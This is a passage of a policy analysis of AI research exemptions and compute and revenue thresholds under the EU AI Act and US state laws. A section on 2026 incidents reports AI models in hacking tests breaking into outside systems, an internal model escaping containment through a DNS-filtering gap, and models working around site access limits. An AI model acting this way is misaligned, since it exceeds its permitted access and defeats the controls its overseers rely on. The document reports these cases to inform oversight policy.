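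Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sees problems with the comparison. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at CERN's particle collider, and the EU's data protection law counts privately funded research as scientific without mentioning scale. A test based on purpose alone is also unclear, because a general discovery about how models learn may be used in a product the next year.

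### One model from training to release

Suppose a company with engineers in San Francisco and Paris trains a large general-purpose model and calls the project research.

The Act does not apply during training because the pre-release exclusion covers the work, and would do so even if the company called the project commercial. However, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply, expects signatories to assess the most serious risks during development as well. A company that plans to release a very capable model therefore has to start assessing those risks early.

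Next, a team spends a month studying how the model works. The science exclusion probably doesn't apply, since the company built a general model rather than one specifically for science. But nobody has put the model into service yet, so the pre-release exclusion still covers it.

The company's engineers then use the model for a year to write software. The Act probably applies from this point, though no court has decided. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union", and the Paris engineers are using it there. This alone changes little, because a coding assistant is not high-risk and the Act imposes almost no duties for it as a system. The more important duties concern the general-purpose model, and they apply only once it is "placed on the market".

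Under Recital 97 of the preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. But the duties for models do not apply if the provider uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only wrote scripts for booking meeting rooms would be exempt. It would be hard to call the work inessential if the model wrote much of the code in a product that the company sells.

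Pistillo finds the case for covering such internal use persuasive but considers the question open. In the Lawfare analysis *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. The case would be weaker if all the engineers were in San Francisco. Even then, the Act might apply, because it covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, which might include research results the company sends to Paris.

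When the company releases its product, the Act clearly applies to both the product and the model inside it, and the company must document the model. By then, the company has used the model internally for a year, possibly without any outsider knowing.

A wrong guess about that year could be expensive. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). At the end of August, the Commission's AI Office reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for documents on their internal security practices (Mondaq, 2026, *AI round up August 2026*). All three already sell models in the EU, so these requests do not show how the Act treats a company that has released nothing.

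### American laws on internal use and universities

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require public transparency reports only when a developer makes a model available to others. But they also require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and to send officials a confidential summary of those risks every quarter.

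Developers must review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. In the example above, the company would decide for itself when its engineers' use became extensive. The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. A developer that retrains a model a little every day in February may never make a change it considers large, even though the model is very different by March.

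The two laws differ in what officials can find out. New York requires large developers to register and renew every two years, while California has no register. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. California's law protects employees who report dangers, but New York's does not. Neither state has an independent way to check the summaries. A federal bill introduced in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody.

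California's thresholds matter most for universities. The state's internal-use duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Several universities have enough revenue to qualify, so only the computation threshold exempts them. At the chip price assumed earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs about $56 million, which is probably far more than any university spends on one model. As chips get cheaper, the richest universities will be able to afford that much computation, which is an example of threshold drift.

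The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. Anyone who acquired all the rights to a model would take on the developer's duties, so a company that bought a university's model outright would not have kept the exemption.

### How firms might fit themselves into the exemptions

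In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) list lawful ways in which firms might save money by complying with the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. They cite estimates that put the cost of compliance as high as €400,000 for some systems, which gives firms a reason to use such tactics.

A firm could present commercial work as research. It might keep the findings secret, or patent them to keep competitors away, and commercialise them later when it can easily afford to comply. It might also run research and product teams side by side, knowing that models and data will probably pass between them. Yew and colleagues call this "willful blindness". As a precedent from outside AI, they cite Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exception in the international whaling rules.

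Their main worry about the open-source exemptions is "open-washing", in which a firm publishes something few people can use. It might withhold the documentation, attach a restrictive licence, or release a model that is too expensive for most people to run. A large firm might also give a model away to undercut smaller rivals.

This taxonomy describes possible conduct and does not measure how often firms engage in it. Yew and colleagues say little avoidance has been documented so far because the Act is new. Some of the tactics have little to do with safety. A company that keeps its discoveries secret may be unhelpful, but it is still doing research, and the science exclusion does not require publication. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on open licences have since dealt with part of the open-washing problem.

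Moving research into products is the most plausible tactic on the list, partly because it can happen without anyone planning it. Companies used LAION's dataset commercially, although LAION itself was doing research. Such transfers are even easier within a single firm, and harder for outsiders to see.

### Incidents at the research stage in 2026

The case for exempting research assumes that little can go wrong before release, because few people use the model and the developer controls the conditions. Several incidents in 2026 weaken that assumption.

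The break-in at Hugging Face in July began during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by Andrš, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did disclose this one to the AI Office.

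*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the public versions' safeguards against hacking.

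Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of roughly one case per 47,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Such incidents are therefore rare, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of these tests should expect a few, and may take months to notice one.

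In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) described cases that Anthropic said had minimal impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

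In another escape on September 20, an internal OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It had already announced a slowdown in August, citing the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

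The companies reported most of this themselves, so other developers may have had undisclosed incidents. The known incidents are enough to show that research is no longer reliably the low-risk stage for the most capable models. In Bradford's terms, the harm per unit of activity has risen, though the number of users has not. OpenAI appears to agree in part. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Such runs, which train a model by rewarding good results, normally fall within the AI Act's pre-release exclusion.

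### The case for protecting research

Most AI research involves nothing like these models. A doctoral student who trains a small network to study how it stores facts cannot afford a compliance department, and the network could not hack into a computer system.

Safety research also needs legal leeway, because it often requires a model that behaves badly. Researchers have trained models with hidden triggers to find out whether safety training removes them. Testers have to switch off a model's safeguards against hacking to measure how well it can hack. The 2026 incidents mostly came to light because companies were running tests and searching the records. If every test brought a heavy legal burden, companies might run fewer of them and know less about their models. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that an exemption drawn too narrowly would discourage useful experiments, while a loose one would be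 easy to exploit.

### Narrower designs

A limit based on purpose works best when it depends on how people use a model rather than what the developer intended. An exemption could end when staff first use the model to work on a product. In the example, the company would have had to comply when its engineers began using the model to write software, instead of a year later. The company would need to log who uses the model and for what, which is easy to do with software.

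A limit on scale would resemble the chemicals law's threshold of one tonne a year or the caps on PredictIt. If the exemption stopped at 10^24 FLOP, it would cover training runs costing up to about $560,000 at the chip price above, enough for nearly all academic work. The limit would need exceptions for unusually large public projects, which officials could approve one at a time, and regular revision, since developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computation.

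Lawmakers could also limit who may use the results. Under New York's 2025 bill, the exemption covers a university's model until a company takes it over. Such a limit would suit academic work but would restrict a company's own laboratory less, because the researchers and the eventual users there have the same employer.

None of these limits would have prevented the hacking incidents, which happened during genuine tests. The chemicals law's requirement that scientific research take place under controlled conditions is more useful for that problem. For AI, this could mean that anyone testing a model with serious hacking ability has to isolate it from the internet, have someone else check the isolation, keep the transcripts and report any escape. The student with the small network would not have to do any of this. Large developers already do some of it voluntarily, so the added cost would be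 modest. Officials would also learn of an escape even when the model was exempt from everything else.

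## Exemptions for small AI developers

A research exemption depends on why a company builds a model, while other exemptions in AI law depend on the size of the company or the model, which is usually easier to check. Lawmakers have measured size by training compute, revenue, assets and number of staff, and a developer can be small by one of these measures and large by another.

### Who falls below each line

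| Law | Full duties start at | What applies below |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumed systemic risk) | Documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 750 staff, or more than €150 million in turnover and €129 million in assets | The same duties, with simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Above 10^26 FLOP, a few light duties; otherwise nothing |
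| Colorado's 2024 law, as passed | 50 employees | Lighter duties for companies that use high-risk systems, but no size relief for developers |

The EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it based on test results or the number of businesses that use it. The states' thresholds don't allow this kind of judgement.

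California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with a similar law that begins to apply the same day. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the three states have set a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all of them. Colorado postponed the start of its law in 2025.

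The state laws mostly do not cover small companies that build on other companies' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer in New York. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a developer as whoever trained the model and drops the 2025 bill's clause on companies that buy a model outright, so such a buyer may have no obligations under the law for that model.

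### The lighter state tier

Developers above both thresholds in the three states must publish a safety framework and follow it. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire an independent auditor every year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered.

Developers with less revenue have much less to do. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they must publish seven basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They also may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Complying would take one person a few days.

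The civil penalties in the New York and Illinois laws, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break both laws but would not risk a fine under either.

The revenue test also lags behind growth, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Suppose a start-up releases its first model in January 2028 and earns $2 billion that year. It stays in the lighter tier until January 1, 2029, and its duty under Illinois law to hire an auditor begins 90 days later. By then it has served customers for about 15 months. But the laws also count the revenue of any company that controls the developer, so a large firm can't stay under the threshold by putting its model in a subsidiary.

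### The EU's relief for "small mid-caps"

The original AI Act gave some relief to small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or assets of up to €43 million. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, extended much of this relief to small mid-caps. These companies have outgrown the first group but still have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million.

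The *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by the law firm CMS and promoted by Microsoft, describes the change as simplifying processes without lowering standards. A small mid-cap that makes a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, can use a simplified documentation form that official assessors must accept. It can also match its quality management to its size and gets priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under supervision.

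The normal maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, it is now whichever is lower, so a company with a turnover of €100 million risks at most €3 million instead of €15 million. The lower limit doesn't apply to prohibited practices, for which the same company still risks up to €35 million.

The EU's general programme of relief for small mid-caps aims to avoid a cliff edge, where a company's obligations jump as it outgrows a size limit, according to European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* (2026). Three parliamentary committees wanted higher limits, of 1,000 staff and €200 million in turnover, but these would only make the jump happen at a larger size. Under the AI Act as amended, a company with a turnover of €150 million faces a maximum fine of €4.5 million for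 breaking the high-risk rules. If its turnover grows to €151 million and its assets are above €129 million, the maximum is €15 million. A maximum that rose gradually with turnover would avoid this jump.

None of this applies to the compute threshold. A company with 20 staff that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP has, in principle, the same systemic-risk duties as Google.

The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system on the market before its deadline stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt the whole model line. A start-up could sell a single copy of its hiring program in November 2027 and a million copies afterwards without taking on the high-risk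 duties. The exemption has an end date only for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

CMS recommends the exemption to businesses as a "strategically valuable opportunity". Many companies will probably lose it within a few years because most software changes often. But it gives companies a reason to leave flawed systems unchanged and, like the 2006 fantasy sports clause, it has no limit on sales.

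### Four ways to measure "small"

In 2024 California's governor commissioned a group of academics to advise on AI policy. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), sorts possible thresholds by what they measure: the developer, the cost of training, the model itself, or its impact.

A developer threshold uses a company's headcount or revenue. Accountants already produce these figures, but the figures are weak evidence of a model's capability. Such a threshold can cover a supermarket chain that trains one modest model and miss a start-up with a very capable one.

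Cost thresholds are measured in money or training compute. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they know before training starts whether a law will apply. However, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

A model threshold bases duties on what a model can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack without help. This is closest to what lawmakers worry about. But a developer learns whether a model meets the threshold only after training, and a weak test can miss an ability that a skilled user would find.

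An impact threshold, such as the EU's 45 million users for very large platforms, measures how widely a product is used. It works for harms that grow with the number of users, but it misses models that a company uses only internally and little-known models that one criminal could use to do great damage.

Bommasani and colleagues preferred compute to other measures of cost but thought it worked best alongside other measures, and they were wary of general developer thresholds. The states followed the advice to combine measures by pairing compute with revenue, but in doing so partly disregarded the concern about developer thresholds. Revenue is still useful as a second test because it shows which companies can afford an audit.

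### How fast the compute line drifts

According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the states' 10^26 figure mirrors an earlier reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. No publicly known model had used that much compute when Biden issued the order.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from language models with less compute. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. The table applies a threefold yearly gain to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, at the chip price used earlier (10^15 operations a second for $2 an hour).

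| Years later | Compute needed to match it | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | $56 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $19 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $6.2 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $2.1 million |

After three years of annual threefold reductions, a developer needs 1/27 as much compute, which would put its model far below the states' threshold and also below the EU's. Counted from the executive order, those three years ended in October 2026, before the New York and Illinois laws had taken effect.

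Epoch's estimate of the halving time ranged from 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed for the same performance could fall by a factor of anywhere from about 6 to nearly 150 in three years. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can help someone build a weapon. But even the slow end of the range would substantially change which models a fixed compute threshold covers. By comparison, if prices rise by 3% a year, the $500 million revenue threshold will lose about a quarter of its real value in ten years.

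Some models that experts consider advanced fall well below the states' compute thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues named eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025, including R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1's base model with roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-thirtieth of the threshold in California's law.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers over time, as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. A law meant to cover only the few most advanced models would need a threshold that rises, while a law meant to cover every model above a certain level of ability would need one that falls.

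The state laws seem to need a falling threshold. They address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model that could do this in 2026 could still do it in 2029, however far the leading companies have advanced by then. Better models may also help defenders, which would lower the danger somewhat, but there is no reason to expect this to offset it fully.

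### Distillation and compute at the time of use

Distillation means training a model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one. The student gains some of the stronger model's ability without repeating that model's training, so training the student can take very little compute.

New York's legislators had anticipated this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. At the chip price above, $5 million buys 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for distilled models was about one-eleventh of the general one. The amended text has no such rule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the final version adopted California's definition of covered models.

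The same change removed a flaw in the 2025 text, which also required the compute for an ordinary frontier model to have cost more than $100 million. At this chip price, $100 million buys 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If the price halved, a developer could have used 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP before the law applied.

All three states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. The EU's total includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which should cover generating a stronger model's answers. Neither the states nor the EU count the compute used to train the stronger model.

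A 2025 experiment by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues shows that the last step can take very little compute. They trained an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about $14 at the price above. When they also made the model reason for longer before answering, it beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. The result was limited to reasoning problems of that kind, and Alibaba had already paid for the expensive part of the training, but $14 of compute will not bring a developer near a legal threshold.

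Developers can stay below a compute threshold by having a model reason longer when it answers, because the laws count only compute used to develop the model. In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that using 10 to 100 times more compute on each answer can replace roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. If this gain added fully to three years of better algorithms, a model trained with 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, for about $210,000, could match the original 10^26 FLOP model on some tasks. The gains probably overlap, so the compute and cost needed are likely to be higher.

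Each answer would also cost much more to produce, which makes the method unattractive to a company whose chatbot has millions of users, but not to a criminal who needs one working attack.

### How many developers are above the lines

By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Only a few, including xAI's Grok 3, were thought to be above 10^26. Both numbers must be higher by now. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26.

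The paper also tests a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep the regulator's workload stable. But the threshold would rise with each new largest run, so it would stop covering models as capable as those it used to cover.

New York and Illinois will start similar registers of large developers in January 2027 and publish the lists. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. No register will cover developers in the lighter state tier or those just below 10^26 FLOP, so officials will know least about the companies that the exemptions cover. The FDA had the same problem with laboratory tests.

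### Who can move the lines, and when

| Line | Who can change the number | Scheduled review | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Evaluation of the whole Act by August 2029 | Unchanged by the July 2026 amendments |
| California | The legislature | Yearly recommendations, first due by January 1, 2027 | None due yet |
| New York | The legislature | Yearly report from January 2028 | None due yet |
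| Illinois | The legislature | Yearly report from January 2029 | None due yet |

The EU has the quickest method. The Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to match a given model falls by less than half in six months, so the procedure is fast enough to keep up if the Commission chooses to use it. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this.

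State officials can only recommend changes to the thresholds. New York's new AI office may write rules to carry out the law and add reporting requirements, but the thresholds are in the statute. Each state's yearly report can include recommended updates, and California's must address the definitions of the developers and models covered. Elsewhere, officials have often been late in carrying out such reviews, and legislators have often ignored them.

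The EU's 2026 regulation made 43 numbered changes to the AI Act, several of them for smaller companies, but did not change the compute threshold. From December 2, 2026, it also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. CMS calls this the first use of the Act's review of prohibited practices. Those images have victims who can complain, and the public could see the harm. When a capable model falls below a compute threshold, nobody is hurt at that moment, and there may be no complaint until something goes wrong.

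Uniform rules may make the state thresholds harder to change. If Illinois alone lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, developers would face two definitions and could fairly object to losing the common standard. Bommasani and colleagues valued consistency between states because it reduces the burden on developers, but they also advised policymakers to prepare to replace a measure when it stops working. To keep the rules uniform, three legislatures would have to agree on the replacement.

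### The case for relief, and the small team with a strong model

Small companies have a good argument about cost, because compliance is a fixed cost of the kind Bradford describes and takes a larger share of their revenue. ACT (2026), a trade association, says its members found the AI Act's high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. The highest estimate that Yew and colleagues cite for compliance, €400,000 for one system, would take a fifth of a company's revenue if it earned €2 million, and less than 0.3% if it earned €150 million.

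The EU's relief for small companies fits this argument quite well. A small company that makes a program for ranking job applicants still has to check that the program works and treats people fairly. The harm the program can do depends largely on how many employers use it, and most such companies will stay small.

The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, because a developer's staff and revenue are poor guides to danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees and no product. That would pay for the chips for about 18 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Such a company could stay in the lighter state tier for years because it sold nothing.

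The findings in California's SB 53 acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly contains the same sentence. New York's findings follow California's closely but omit that sentence. California's exemption for small developers was therefore a deliberate decision to wait, but the law contains no test for deciding when the wait should end.

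Suppose a proper programme of safety tests costs a developer $2 million a year and halves the chance that its model contributes to a disaster costing $1 billion, the damage figure in the state laws. If that chance is p per year, the programme prevents an expected annual loss of 0.5 × p × $1 billion, so it is worth its cost when p is above 0.4%. This threshold is the same for a developer with $10 million in revenue as for one with $10 billion, and whether p exceeds it depends on the model's abilities rather than the developer's revenue. But the smaller developer would spend a fifth of its revenue on the tests and might not survive.
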